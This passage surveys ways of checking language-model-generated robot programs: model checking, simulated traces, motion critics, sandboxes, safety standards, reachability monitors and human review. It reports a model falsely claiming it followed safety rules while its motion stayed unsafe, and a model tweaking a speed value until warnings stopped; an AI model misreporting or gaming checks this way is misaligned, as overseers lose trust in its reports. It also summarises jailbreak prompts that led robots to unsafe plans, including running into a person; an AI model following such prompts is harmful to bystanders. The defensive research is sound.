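(counter, empty)   -> (counter, holding)
(counter, holding) -> (laptop, holding) or (floor, holding)
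(laptop, holding)  -> (sink, holding)
(floor, holding)   -> (sink, holding)
(sink, holding)    -> (sink, empty)
```

Starting from the first state, the model checker follows the arrows until it finds no new states. It reaches six, and `(laptop, holding)` breaks the rule. It then returns the steps that lead there: pick up the mug, then move toward the sink. If the builders can guarantee that `move_toward` keeps clear of the laptop, they can remove that route from the model. The checker then reaches five states, none of which breaks the rule, so the rule holds for every run of the model.

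A counterexample to the second formula is a run that never reaches the sink. If a chair can block the robot, `(floor, holding)` needs an arrow back to itself, and the checker reports a run in which the robot stays there forever.

Larger models quickly become hard to check. Ten objects that can each be in eight places have 8¹⁰ arrangements, about a billion. The model also has to divide continuous space into a finite number of regions. Signal temporal logic can express rules about measured distances and times directly. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses it for robot motion, but applies it to particular planned motions instead of exploring every possible one.

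| Check | What it needs besides the program | What a pass establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden names | a list of names | the listed constructs are absent | the list covers what matters |
| Syntax rules | patterns to look for | no call matches a bad pattern | the pattern captures the fault |
| Types | declarations for the primitives | values fit the functions that receive them | the declarations are true |
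| Interval analysis | ranges of the inputs | results stay within bounds | the ranges are right |
| Solver | input ranges and a property | the property holds for all those inputs | the translation into formulas is right |
| Model checking | a model and a temporal formula | the formula holds for every run of the model | the model includes every relevant outcome |

### Two verifiers for robots

*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses Z3 to check programs for a robot arm. A language model writes a specification of the task and a program, and revises the program if Z3 finds that it doesn't meet the specification. A planner then checks each of the program's skills in order to see whether its preconditions hold, given what the robot has observed so far. A small language model also rates how likely each skill is to succeed. When the combined score is too low, for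 example because it is unknown whether a drawer is locked, the system generates and runs a short program to find out.

Checking programs with the Z3 solver added little by itself. Averaged over the simulated tasks with missing information, plain generated programs succeeded in 23% of trials, programs with the Z3 check in 25%, and the full system in 63%. A program can match its specification and still fail, for example by trying to open a locked drawer. Most of the improvement came from the later steps, which include moving the robot to gather information, so a reviewer can't approve the final program before the robot moves.

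On a physical arm, the full system raised success from 11% to 58% and reduced the number of irreversible actions from 53 to 7. Even with complete information, it failed in almost a third of trials. Success on one group of tasks stayed at 20% because the arm often missed a light switch, a fault that doesn't appear in the code. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. With o3, a stronger model, the system raised success on the longest simulated tasks from 45% to 75%.

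Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, start from hazards instead. Their system, SafeGate, has a library of hazard templates that people write, drawing on a safety standard for personal care robots. A language model lists the possible hazards of a command, and the software matches them to templates. The matching templates supply a contract of three parts:

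- invariants, which must hold in every state
- guards, which must hold before a particular action
- abort conditions, which stop the robot if they become true

In the mug example, the laptop rule would be an invariant, and `holding(mug)` could be a guard on `place`. SafeGate then steps through the plan without running it. After each action, it updates a list of facts, such as where the objects are and what the robot holds, and uses Z3 to check them against the contract. The facts describe only the situation before and after each action, so if a single action takes the mug from the counter to the sink, the plan can pass the check even though the mug crosses the laptop on the way.

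On a benchmark of 230 commands, two earlier constraint-based systems accepted 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. SafeGate accepted none of them and still accepted 93% of the safe ones. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 52% of the safe ones. The benchmark tested only SafeGate's decisions to accept or reject commands. Obi and colleagues also checked plans on a physical robot but give no success rates for those checks.

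### Who writes the specification

Obi and colleagues point out that a constraint check catches only what an engineer thought to include. For example, the highest-scoring steel mill program had passed all three safety proofs, but it stopped making progress on some jobs outside the audited ranges. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres but got stuck at 5.400015. The remaining 3.400015 millimetres slightly exceeded the largest permitted reduction of 3.4, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 millimetres instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 millimetre, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated the request until time ran out.

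None of the 11 specifications required progress. Siboni and colleagues note that the fault would have been caught by one more line requiring a reduction of at least 1 millimetre whenever that much remains and the mill permits it. The mug task has the same gap, since a robot that never moves complies with both of the site's rules.

SafeGate is meant to reduce such omissions by using a language model to look for hazards. If a hazard has no template, the system withholds approval and prompts the user to create one. This works only for hazards the model detects.

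A language model can also write the specification. *As You Wish* (2026), on mission planning in agriculture, uses a separate language model to write the logic for the formal check. But two models given the same instruction can misinterpret it in the same way. If the program omits the return trip in "come back and tell me" and the specification doesn't require one, the program will still pass the check.

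A formula can also be valid but state the wrong rule:

G (holding(mug) → F ¬above(mug, laptop))

This formula resembles the laptop rule, but it requires only that a mug in the robot's hand is clear of the laptop sooner or later. A mug that passes over the laptop on its way to the sink satisfies it. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a formal statement can compile without being a correct translation of the original. They add that translating formal statements back into ordinary language is easier. A model could therefore restate the formula in English for whoever made the rule, although it might make a mistake there too.

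People also write faulty conditions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed runs of OpenRUA, a system in which a coding agent controls robots. In about a quarter of these runs, the test for success included a condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

### What the words in the formula refer to

Even with the right formula, somebody has to define `above(mug, laptop)`. The definition might cover only the laptop's outline, or add a 10-centimetre margin for splashes. It might also include the open screen. A model checker gives the same result in each case, because it treats the predicate as a label that is true in some states and false in others. On the robot, software has to compute the label from detections, which can be wrong.

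The descriptions of the primitives raise a similar problem. In the small model above, picking up the mug always works. If the grasp can fail, the model also needs a state in which the program continues with an empty gripper. The checker will then find runs where the robot goes to the sink and opens its gripper with nothing in it. The model must also include the case where the mug slips out on the way. The checker can't add these outcomes itself, so the builders have to learn from trials how the gripper fails and put each kind of failure into the model.

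The formula also leaves out the coffee. If the robot puts the mug down next to the laptop and then knocks the mug over with its elbow, coffee can run into the keyboard without breaking the rule, because the robot was no longer holding the mug.

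## Checking simulated runs and planned motion

A static check can't examine the route `move_toward` will take with the mug, because the planner hasn't computed it yet. Running the program in a simulator produces a route and a record of every call. Software can check both before the real robot moves, though each run covers only one situation.

### From a prompt to pass or fail

RoboEval, the benchmark for service robots that Hu and colleagues built, tests generated programs in three steps:

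prompt → program

program + world state → trace

trace + constraint → pass or fail

A language model writes the program, and a symbolic simulator runs it. The simulator tracks facts such as "the robot is in the lobby" but not shapes or forces. Its world state lists the rooms, the people, and the objects. It also specifies which objects the robot can pick up, where the people are, and how they answer questions. The simulator records each robot skill the program calls, with its arguments, in a trace. An evaluator then compares the trace with a constraint written in a simplified temporal logic.

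The evaluator needs the whole trace because a correct final answer can be a lucky guess. If the task is to count the conference rooms that have no markers, a program might announce the correct number without visiting any of the rooms.

One of the paper's examples is to tell Alice, in her office, to meet the user in the lobby if she would like to have lunch now. A correct program could be:

```python
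go_to("Alice's office")
answer = ask("Alice", "Would you like to have lunch now?", ["Yes", "No"])
if answer == "Yes":
    say("Please go to the lobby for lunch.")
```

This task needs at least two world states, one in which Alice says yes and one in which she says no. Each has its own constraint:

- If she says yes, the trace must contain the trip to her office, then the question, then the message.
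- If she says no, the trace must contain the trip and then the question, with no message after the question.

A program without the `if` line passes in the first world and fails in the second. Hu and colleagues found it easier to write a short constraint for each world than one formula for both.

A faulty run can still pass these short constraints. Suppose the robot asks Alice, she says yes, and the robot then drives to the lobby and gives the message there. The trace passes because it contains the trip, the question and the message in the right order, but Alice never hears the message. A stricter constraint would forbid any `go_to` between the question and the message. Speaking in the wrong place was one of the most common faults in RoboEval.

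### Five sampled worlds

Hu and colleagues also used the simulator to screen programs before they reach a robot, a method called rejection sampling. If a program causes an error in the simulator, the language model keeps writing new ones until one passes or the retries run out.

The researchers wrote each world state in the benchmark, so they know what it contains. Before a real task, nobody knows where everyone is or how they will answer, so the screening simulator keeps the permanent facts, such as the list of rooms, and sets the rest at random. Each program runs in five such worlds.

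The screening checks only for Python errors and impossible actions, because checking for more would require a person to write new constraints for every task. The lunch program without its `if` would pass all five runs. All five models still performed better as the retry limit rose from 2 to 4, 8 and 100, but for some tasks PaLM 2, Code Llama and StarCoder never wrote a program that ran without errors.

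Five worlds are also few. If a fault appears in 10% of worlds, the chance that five independent samples all miss it is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Suppose half of a model's programs have this fault and the other half have none. With unlimited retries, 37% of the programs that pass the screening will still be faulty. A 95% chance of catching the fault takes 29 worlds, and if the fault appears in only 1% of worlds, it takes 299.

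These figures apply only to the worlds that the sampler generates. If it never generates a locked office, more runs will not show what the program does at a locked door.

Three of the RoboEval researchers later built a simulator that runs each program 100 times. *ROBO-INSTRUCT* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) used it to filter training data for smaller models. The simulator generates the world as the program runs. When a program first calls `is_in_room("apple")`, the simulator randomly sets whether there is an apple and stores the result. If there is none and the program calls `pick("apple")` anyway, the run fails. A fault that affects 10% of these worlds has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of going undetected in 100 runs.

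One fault it caught is hard to find by reading the code. A program carries toys to the living room but puts a toy down only if there isn't one there already. The first delivery works, but on the second the robot finds the first toy and keeps holding the new one, so in the third room it tries to pick up a toy with a full gripper. A test with only two rooms would miss this.

About 51% of the programs had errors at first, and about 15% of the instructions still had no valid program after ten more attempts.

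### Critics that read the motion

The mug program would pass a symbolic simulation as long as the world contained a mug and a sink. The trace might include `speed=0.4` but not the path, so the simulation would not check the laptop rule.

*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) checks the planned motion of a small robot arm. GPT-4o writes a program for the arm, and software calculates how the arm would move. The resulting trace lists the joint angles, the position of every link (a rigid section of the arm) and the distances between links at each recorded time. Five critics examine this trace, and each returns "OK", "Warning" or "Error" with an explanation.

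| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space use | the volume that the arm's links span during the run | over half the allowed workspace | outside the workspace |
| Collision | the gap between the gripper and a box around each object | gap below a set distance | gripper and box overlap |
| Joint speed | the speed of a point on each link | above the recommended speed | above the robot's maximum |
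| Gripper pose | how fast the gripper moves in the direction its fingers point | score reaches a first threshold | score reaches a second threshold |
| Pinch points | gaps between links, where a hand could get trapped | gap below a set distance | gap below a smaller distance |

With simpler notation, the joint-speed critic works like this:

```python
def joint_speed(trace, recommended, maximum):
    flag = "OK"
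    for before, after in zip(trace, trace[1:]):
        seconds = (after.time - before.time) / 1000
        for link in after.position:
            moved = distance(before.position[link], after.position[link])
            speed = moved / seconds
            if speed > maximum:
                return "Error"
            if speed > recommended:
                flag = "Warning"
    return flag
```

The critic calculates each link's speed between neighbouring moments by dividing the distance the link moved by the time between them. If a link moves 0.06 metres in 50 milliseconds, its speed is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2 metres per second. This is above the recommended 1 metre per second, so the critic returns a warning, provided the robot's maximum is higher than 1.2.

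The critic's name is slightly misleading, because the critic uses the speed of a point in space as a stand-in for how fast the joint turns. A joint turning at 3 radians (nearly half a revolution) per second moves a point 10 centimetres from its axis at only 0.3 metres per second, so a fast twist of the wrist could pass the check.

For the mug program, the site would have to replace the recommended speed with its own limit of 0.25 metres per second. The critic would then flag any link that moves more than 1.25 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, wherever the speed came from in the code. At 0.4 metres per second, the mug moves 2 centimetres in that time.

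None of the five critics covers the laptop rule. The collision critic flags only a gripper that gets too close to an object, so a mug carried high over the laptop would pass. The site would have to add a sixth critic. Kim and colleagues designed the system so that builders can add critics without changing the language model.

Such a critic could also report how closely the robot came to breaking the rule. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, call this number the satisfaction margin. If the mug has to stay at least 30 centimetres from the laptop horizontally, the margin is

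margin = smallest distance during the run − 0.30

If the recorded distances are 0.52, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.38 metres, the margin is 0.03. The run passes, but by only 3 centimetres.

### Rules in the prompt or checks on the motion

Kim and colleagues compared two ways of using the critics' rules. The simpler one put the rules in the prompt and had the model check its own program. The other ran the critics on the motion and sent their findings back to the model. Both versions had up to five attempts at each of three tasks, and the five critics scored the resulting programs from 0 to 10.

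| Task | Rules in the prompt: score (attempts) | External critics: score (attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 (2) | 8 (5) |
| Sorting | 8 (3) | 8 (5) |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 (2) | 7 (5) |
| Average | 6.3 (2.3) | 7.7 (5.0) |

When the prompt included the rules, the model usually stopped early because it judged its program finished. It often wrote that it had followed the rules, for instance by calling `reduce_speed(25)` for safety, when the motion was still unsafe. An auditor should therefore check such statements against the trace.

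The scores are weaker evidence because they cover only three tasks, and the external critics that gave one version feedback also set the scores. That version also used more than twice as many attempts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra attempts.

A total out of 10 can also hide a serious fault. In Kim and colleagues' user study, each critic gives 2 points for no issue, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error, so a program that scores 8 may have two warnings or one error, such as a collision. No critic checks whether the robot completed the task, so a program also needs to pass a check like RoboEval's.

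Neither version reliably fixed pinch points. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit of five attempts, the arm's starting position and the small set of functions the model could call. Having so few functions limits the model's repairs. In response to speed warnings, for example, it kept changing the number in `reduce_speed` until the warnings stopped, and didn't try a different movement.

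### The same critics on a VLA's motion

The critics use positions and times, so they work equally well on motion from a VLA. Once software converts the joint angles in a chunk from π0 into link positions, the joint-speed critic can check the whole chunk before the robot executes any of it.

The collision critic also needs the objects' positions, which the chunk doesn't contain. Some systems run a separate vision model to find them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, which uses the VLA's own attention (internal weights that indicate which parts of the image it is using) to identify the object the robot is supposed to handle.

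When a critic finds a fault in a generated program's motion, a language model can rewrite the program. A VLA outputs chunks of numbers rather than a program, so the software has to request another chunk or change the numbers. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) takes the second approach with π0, adjusting a whole chunk at once to keep the arm away from obstacles. In one example, the arm goes around a bottle and still completes the task. But *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that such changes can take the robot into situations unlike those in the VLA's training demonstrations.

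To look beyond the next chunk, the critics need a simulated run, and for a VLA the simulation also has to generate camera images.

### Where the simulation differs from the room

RoboCritics reads the positions of objects from a file. If the laptop's position in the file is off by 5 centimetres, the run that passed with 3 centimetres to spare may break the rule on the real counter. To allow for such errors, the site could measure how far simulated distances were off in earlier runs. If the error was at most 6 centimetres in 95% of them, the site could require a margin of at least 6 centimetres. Wan and colleagues describe a formal version of this method, called conformal prediction.

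In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such errors matter. They built a simulated scene from a recording of one successful run on a real robot, then had a coding agent practise in it and revise its program. When they made the objects 10% too large or small, or the table 2 centimetres too low, some programs that had always worked in the correct scene failed every time. A loosely worded test for success also gave a score of 100% to a program that knocked a carton flat, which should have counted as a failure.

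To catch such errors, Sun and colleagues replay the recorded movements in the simulated scene. The real robot succeeded with these movements, so the simulated one should be able to grasp and move the objects in much the same way. They also compare the objects' outlines in the simulated and real images. The final program that passed in simulation then runs unchanged on the real robot, without calling a language model. On the robot that supplied the recordings, the programs succeeded in 97% of simulated trials. In 280 real trials on that robot and three others, they succeeded in 80%. These figures cover different sets of robots, so they don't isolate the effect of the simulation.

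Industrial simulators can reproduce the behaviour of the real robot's controller, as ABB's RobotStudio does. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) uses RobotStudio's error logs and signals to correct generated programs. This can expose a wrong signal or an unreachable position, but it depends on the simulated workstation matching the real one.

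People are harder to simulate than furniture because they move. RoboCritics uses a static scene, and RoboEval gives each person a fixed location. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres in five seconds, so a person may enter a path that was clear in the simulation while the robot is still moving along it. A simulation can include walking people, but it then tests the program only against the movements that someone thought to include.

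RoboEval leaves out contact, and RoboCritics uses a simple grip action that ignores the object's shape. Sun and colleagues simulate contact, but their checks can't confirm an object's weight or how slippery it is, because changing either hardly affects the replay or the outlines. Sun and colleagues therefore vary both at random during practice. For the mug, the random weights would have to account for the coffee, since a full mug and an empty one can have the same outline.

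## Sandboxes and limits enforced while the robot runs

A program can pass every check in advance, and the robot running it can still encounter a person who wasn't in the simulation. Operators therefore also need two kinds of limit during the run. A digital boundary, or sandbox, restricts the files, network connections and other software that the program can reach, while a physical boundary restricts the robot's motion. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of defences, covers both, including controlled execution environments and filters that reject plans leading to unsafe states.

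### A list of functions is not a sandbox

Liang and colleagues give Python's `exec` a dictionary of the functions that a generated program may call. For the mug program, this step would look roughly like this:

```python
allowed = {"find": find, "pick": pick, "place": place,
           "near": near, "move_toward": move_toward}
exec(program, allowed, {})
```

Python looks up the program's function names in the dictionary passed to `exec`, so calling `throw` raises an error if it isn't listed. This catches accidental mistakes, but it doesn't limit the program to the five listed functions. `exec` also adds Python's standard built-in functions, including one that opens files, unless the dictionary provides its own set.

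Even without the built-ins, the program would not be isolated, because it still runs in the same process as the software that called it, with the same memory and permissions. Python objects also carry references to other objects, so a program may reach things that are not on the list. If it gets stuck in a loop, it can block the rest of that process, possibly including the code meant to stop it.

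Isolation has to come from the operating system. A separate process has its own memory, can run under an account with few permissions, and can be shut down from outside after a time limit. A container adds a private file system and can block network access and limit memory and processor time. Containers usually share the core of the host's operating system, so operators who expect hostile code often prefer a virtual machine or a separate computer.

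The isolated program controls the robot by sending requests, such as "move toward the sink at 0.4", through a narrow interface to a separate robot server. The server checks the function name and arguments before acting, and it can reject the value 0.4 regardless of how the program arrived at it.

CodeActionBench, the simulated benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, has an interface of this kind with 29 robot functions. A timeout or an aborted movement interrupts the program and erases its variables. The researchers disabled the file, shell and web tools of one commercial coding agent and ran another in a read-only sandbox without web search, so that neither could look up the objects' true positions. Each task caps total movement time at 60 simulated seconds or five times the length of a demonstration, whichever is longer. A similar cap would end the mug program's `while` loop if `near("sink")`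 never returned true.

None of these restrictions keeps the mug away from the laptop. A sandbox can block websites because the task doesn't need them, but it has to allow `move_toward` because the task requires moving the arm. Guards for software agents have the same limitation. PromptGuard, part of the LlamaFirewall system by Chennabasappa and colleagues, searches incoming text for instructions that try to take over an agent, but it has no information about the arm's position.

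### Speed, force and space

Engineers were limiting the motion of industrial robots long before language models could program them. The main international standard is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, lists these safety functions from the part on robot applications:

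| Safety function | Required? | Effect | Default reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | yes | ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | yes | ends the hazardous functions that protective devices are meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | yes | keeps speed to a set limit of at most 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | under certain conditions | triggers a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |

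PL (performance level) and SIL (safety integrity level) are scales for how often a safety function may fail. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation.

The cap of 250 millimetres per second happens to equal the mug site's limit near people. In reduced-speed mode, an industrial arm would have to stay within the cap even if the program requested 0.4 metres per second. But the part of the ISO standard on industrial robots excludes service robots and consumer products, so it doesn't cover a mug-carrying robot in a home.

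That part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), also covers speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops when a person comes too close. In simplified form, the distance it has to keep is

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.4 metres per second while the robot moves toward them at 0.4 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, and it travels 6 centimetres while braking. To stop before they touch, it needs a separation of 0.56 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.66 metres. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second reduces this only to about 0.62 metres, because most of the distance comes from the person's walking.

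Power and force limiting restricts how hard the robot can press, which helps protect a person the sensors have missed. It doesn't protect a laptop from spilled coffee, since the robot can spill the coffee without its arm hitting anything.

A workspace fence suits the laptop better. The controller keeps the hand out of a box-shaped region above the laptop, regardless of which program is running. The box has fixed coordinates, so if someone moves the laptop, the fence no longer protects it. Software could update the box from camera images, but the fence would then depend on the detector's accuracy. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) also covers safeguards around the whole robot cell, such as barriers or sensors that stop the robot when somebody walks in.

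Stopping can cause harm too. If the gripper needs power to hold on and the stop cuts the power, the robot drops the mug.

These physical limits work only if the sandbox stops the generated program from changing them. If the interface included a function like `set_speed_limit`, a program could raise the limit and then drive at the new speed.

Planners provide a weaker limit. In CodeActionBench, the motion functions reject a target if the planner finds no way to reach it, and they stop movements that stall. One function moves the hand in small steps until the fingers touch something. The planner checks only whether the arm can reach a target, so it may accept a point directly above a laptop even when moving there is unsafe.

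### Predicting where the robot could go

A moving arm needs some distance to stop, so a fence that reacts only when the hand crosses it is too late. Run-time monitors therefore look ahead, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two designs. A run-time shield intercepts each proposed action and changes it as little as possible, while run-time assurance switches to a simpler, verified controller when danger is near.

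*LabGuard* (2026), on rules for laboratory robots, names control barrier functions as a classical method. In the simplest case, such a function ties the permitted speed v toward a forbidden region to the remaining distance d:

v ≤ k · d

With k = 1 per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.25 metres per second from 25 centimetres away, but only 0.05 metres per second from 5 centimetres away.

Reachability analysis instead calculates every position the robot could end up in. Suppose the mug moves in a straight line toward the laptop, whose edge is at 1.00 metres. The mug starts at 0.60 metres, give or take 1 centimetre. In several hundred recorded one-second movements, the distance travelled never differed from the commanded distance by more than 2 centimetres, and the method adds 1 centimetre for conditions that fall between the recorded ones. The plan is to move at 0.25 metres per second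 for one second and then at 0.10 for another.

| Time | Expected position | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| now | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| after 1 second | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| after 2 seconds | 0.95 | 0.88 to 1.02 |

The expected position is 5 centimetres short of the laptop, but some of the possible positions are above it, so the monitor blocks the plan. With a second speed of 0.05, the range of possible positions ends at 0.97 metres. If braking adds up to 2 centimetres, the mug still stops by 0.99 metres, and the monitor can let the robot move.

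*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to wheeled robots. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance readings and the goal, and proposes forward and turning speeds for the next few steps. The software uses 600 recorded steps of earlier driving to calculate the region the robot could reach at each step. If a region touches an obstacle, the software tries to adjust the speeds. If it finds no safe adjustment in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan.

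Hafez and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe under this procedure. The robot starts in a safe state, and every plan the software accepts ends with a stop. Therefore, when no new plan is safe, the robot can finish the old one and stay where it is.

The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, that disturbances stay within a known bound and that the robot can always brake. People moving around a kitchen would violate the first assumption. The second is hard to meet even in a simulated house, where the robot's laser scanner took 19 readings across 90 degrees, or one every 5 degrees. At a distance of 2 metres, the readings are about 17 centimetres apart, so the scanner could miss a chair leg.

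The simulated robot had no collisions in the reported tests, and a small physical car also reached its goal without hitting anything. Each check took between 0.04 seconds (three obstacles, three steps ahead) and 0.22 seconds (five obstacles, ten steps ahead). The checks were fast enough to keep up with GPT-4o, which could supply at most about 1.5 plans per second.

### Guards that check the plan

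A robot can cause harm without breaking any speed or force limit, for example by parking in front of an emergency exit. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built RoboGuard to catch plans like this (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025).

In RoboGuard, the designer writes general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A language model that never sees the user's messages applies these rules to the robot's current map of places and objects, and writes the results as formulas in temporal logic. If there is a person in region 2, for example, a formula might forbid `goto("region_2")`. RoboGuard then steps through the plan's function calls and replaces the plan if it breaks a formula. In one test, the planner had instructions to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a new formula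 and blocked the approach.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In simulation, the most effective of these attacks led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The figure rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state. On a physical wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. That test used only 35 harmful prompts, so even if they were independent, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%.

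The failures came from missing or inadequate formulas. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard's proof covers only compliance with the formulas, so it doesn't extend to hazards that the model overlooked or that were missing from the map. Ravichandran and colleagues add that temporal logic may be unsuitable where the physics of motion matters, so RoboGuard can't replace a speed limit.

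Guards can also slow the robot down. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the time that guards add to safe tasks. RoboGuard added 7.59 seconds per task, and RoboSafe, which reasons about every low-level action, added 22.81. AgentSpec, which only matches text and robot states against fixed rules, added almost no time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that RoboGuard filters plans before execution but doesn't continuously monitor the robot as it carries them out. RoboGuard could stop a robot from setting off with a mug, but it wouldn't notice if the mug started to slip.

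### The same limits on a VLA

A speed limiter between the model and the motors works the same way whether the commands come from a VLA or a program. Force limits, fences and reachability checks also work for both. In the experiments by Hafez and colleagues, the language model supplied the speeds directly instead of writing a program.

Physical limits are therefore not an advantage of code, but code does make it easier to restrict which operations the robot performs, and in what order. For the mug program, the robot server could use a small table:

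```python
next_calls = {
    "empty":   {"find", "near", "move_toward", "pick"},
    "holding": {"find", "near", "move_toward", "place"},
}
```

The server tracks whether the gripper is empty and refuses any call that isn't in the matching row of its table. If the gripper is empty, it can reject a `place` call before the arm moves. A VLA's output has no named operations to compare with such a table. The server can detect that the gripper is about to close, but it would need another perception model to determine whether the fingers are around the mug or the laptop's screen. Where a separate model gives the VLA written subtasks, a guard like RoboGuard could check those, though the VLA might still do something else.

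This advantage depends on which functions the list includes. Liang and colleagues let some programs set the robot's velocity directly, and a list that includes a function for doing so permits almost any route. The list also doesn't restrict what the arm does during a call to a vision-language-action model (VLA); only the physical limits do.

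## Human review before execution

A speed limiter or a fence doesn't stop a robot from slowly doing the wrong task. Someone who reads the program before it runs may notice the mistake. In the procedure that Vemprala and colleagues described for ChatGPT, a person must approve the code before it goes onto the robot. Experiments with ordinary software suggest that people miss a good share of the faults in code they didn't write, and experience at one company suggests that they comment on less of the code when there is more to review.

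### A precaution that jams the gripper

The program that carries toys to the living room, which Robo-Instruct's simulator rejected, is a good test for a reader. This reconstruction fails in the way that Hu and colleagues describe:

```python
for room in get_all_rooms():
    if room != "living room":
        go_to(room)
        if is_in_room("toy"):
            pick("toy")
            go_to("living room")
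            if not is_in_room("toy"):
                place("toy")
```

Suppose there is a toy in the bedroom, the study and the hall, and none in the living room.

| Toy from | Is there already a toy in the living room? | What the robot does | Gripper afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | no | puts the toy down | empty |
| study | yes, the one from the bedroom | skips `place` | holding a toy |
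| hall | the program fails before the robot gets there | tries to pick up a second toy | error |

A reviewer who checks the code line by line will probably approve it. Every function exists, the steps are in a sensible order, and the last `if` looks like a precaution. To find the fault by tracing the program, the reviewer has to follow the loop into its third pass and keep track of both the gripper and the living room.

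A reader can find the bug more quickly by using a loop invariant, a condition that must hold at the start of every pass. Here the gripper must be empty, because `pick` fails otherwise. The reader then only has to check whether every route through the loop leaves the gripper empty, and the route that skips `place` doesn't. Deleting the last `if` fixes the program.

Hu and colleagues print this program beside three others whose faults they consider easy for people to recognise, though they didn't test this with any readers.

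### How many faults readers find

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested people who read code, though not robot code. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with help from a language model. The researchers then planted faults, such as an off-by-one number or a reversed condition, in both methods and in a third that the participant had never seen. The participants had to find the faults without running the code.

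| Code | Faults found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| written with the model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

An operator who has spent half an hour prompting a model for a robot program is roughly in the position of the second row. An independent reviewer is in that of the third. If such a reviewer finds each fault with a probability of 66.9%, independently of the others, the chance of finding all the faults in a program with three is

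0.669³ ≈ 0.30

or 30%. The participants also wrongly marked correct code more often when it was new to them, in 17 of 134 cases.

Real reviews may well go worse, because these participants knew that the code contained faults and had a description of what each method should do. In their own code, they said that remembering the original led them to 59% of the faults they found. Someone who reads a freshly generated robot program has no original to remember. But a real reviewer can run the program in a simulator, which the experiment didn't allow.

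In the earlier programming phase, the participants could test their code before submitting it, and nobody had told them they would later have to find faults in it. Ten said afterwards that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

Beginners do much worse. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 32 students from introductory programming courses to predict what short Python functions written by a model would return. The students succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. One of the faulty functions should reverse every word in a list and then sort the list, but it then reverses the words again. A comment above each step describes that step correctly, so a student who checks the comments against the code finds no mismatch.

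Zi and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the students' difficulties. Warnings may not eliminate this bias. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which people assumed that generated code was correct even after being told it might contain bugs. It also cites older research on spreadsheets, whose users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

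### Critics and a Fix button

Software can point reviewers to possible faults. In RoboCritics, for example, critics check a program's planned motion and list warnings on a web page that also has a chat window and a simulation. Each warning has a "Fix" button, which sends the problem to the language model and returns a revised program.

Kim and colleagues tested the page with 18 people aged 19 to 68, split into two groups, only one of which had the critics. Everyone had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks, and the critics scored the resulting programs from 0 to 10.

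| Task | Average score with critics | Average score without critics | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the critics made no difference. The first two results are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The third has the largest gap but isn't significant, because the scores for breakfast varied so much. With 18 people, even the significant results are fragile. Neither would pass the strictest common correction for testing three tasks, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

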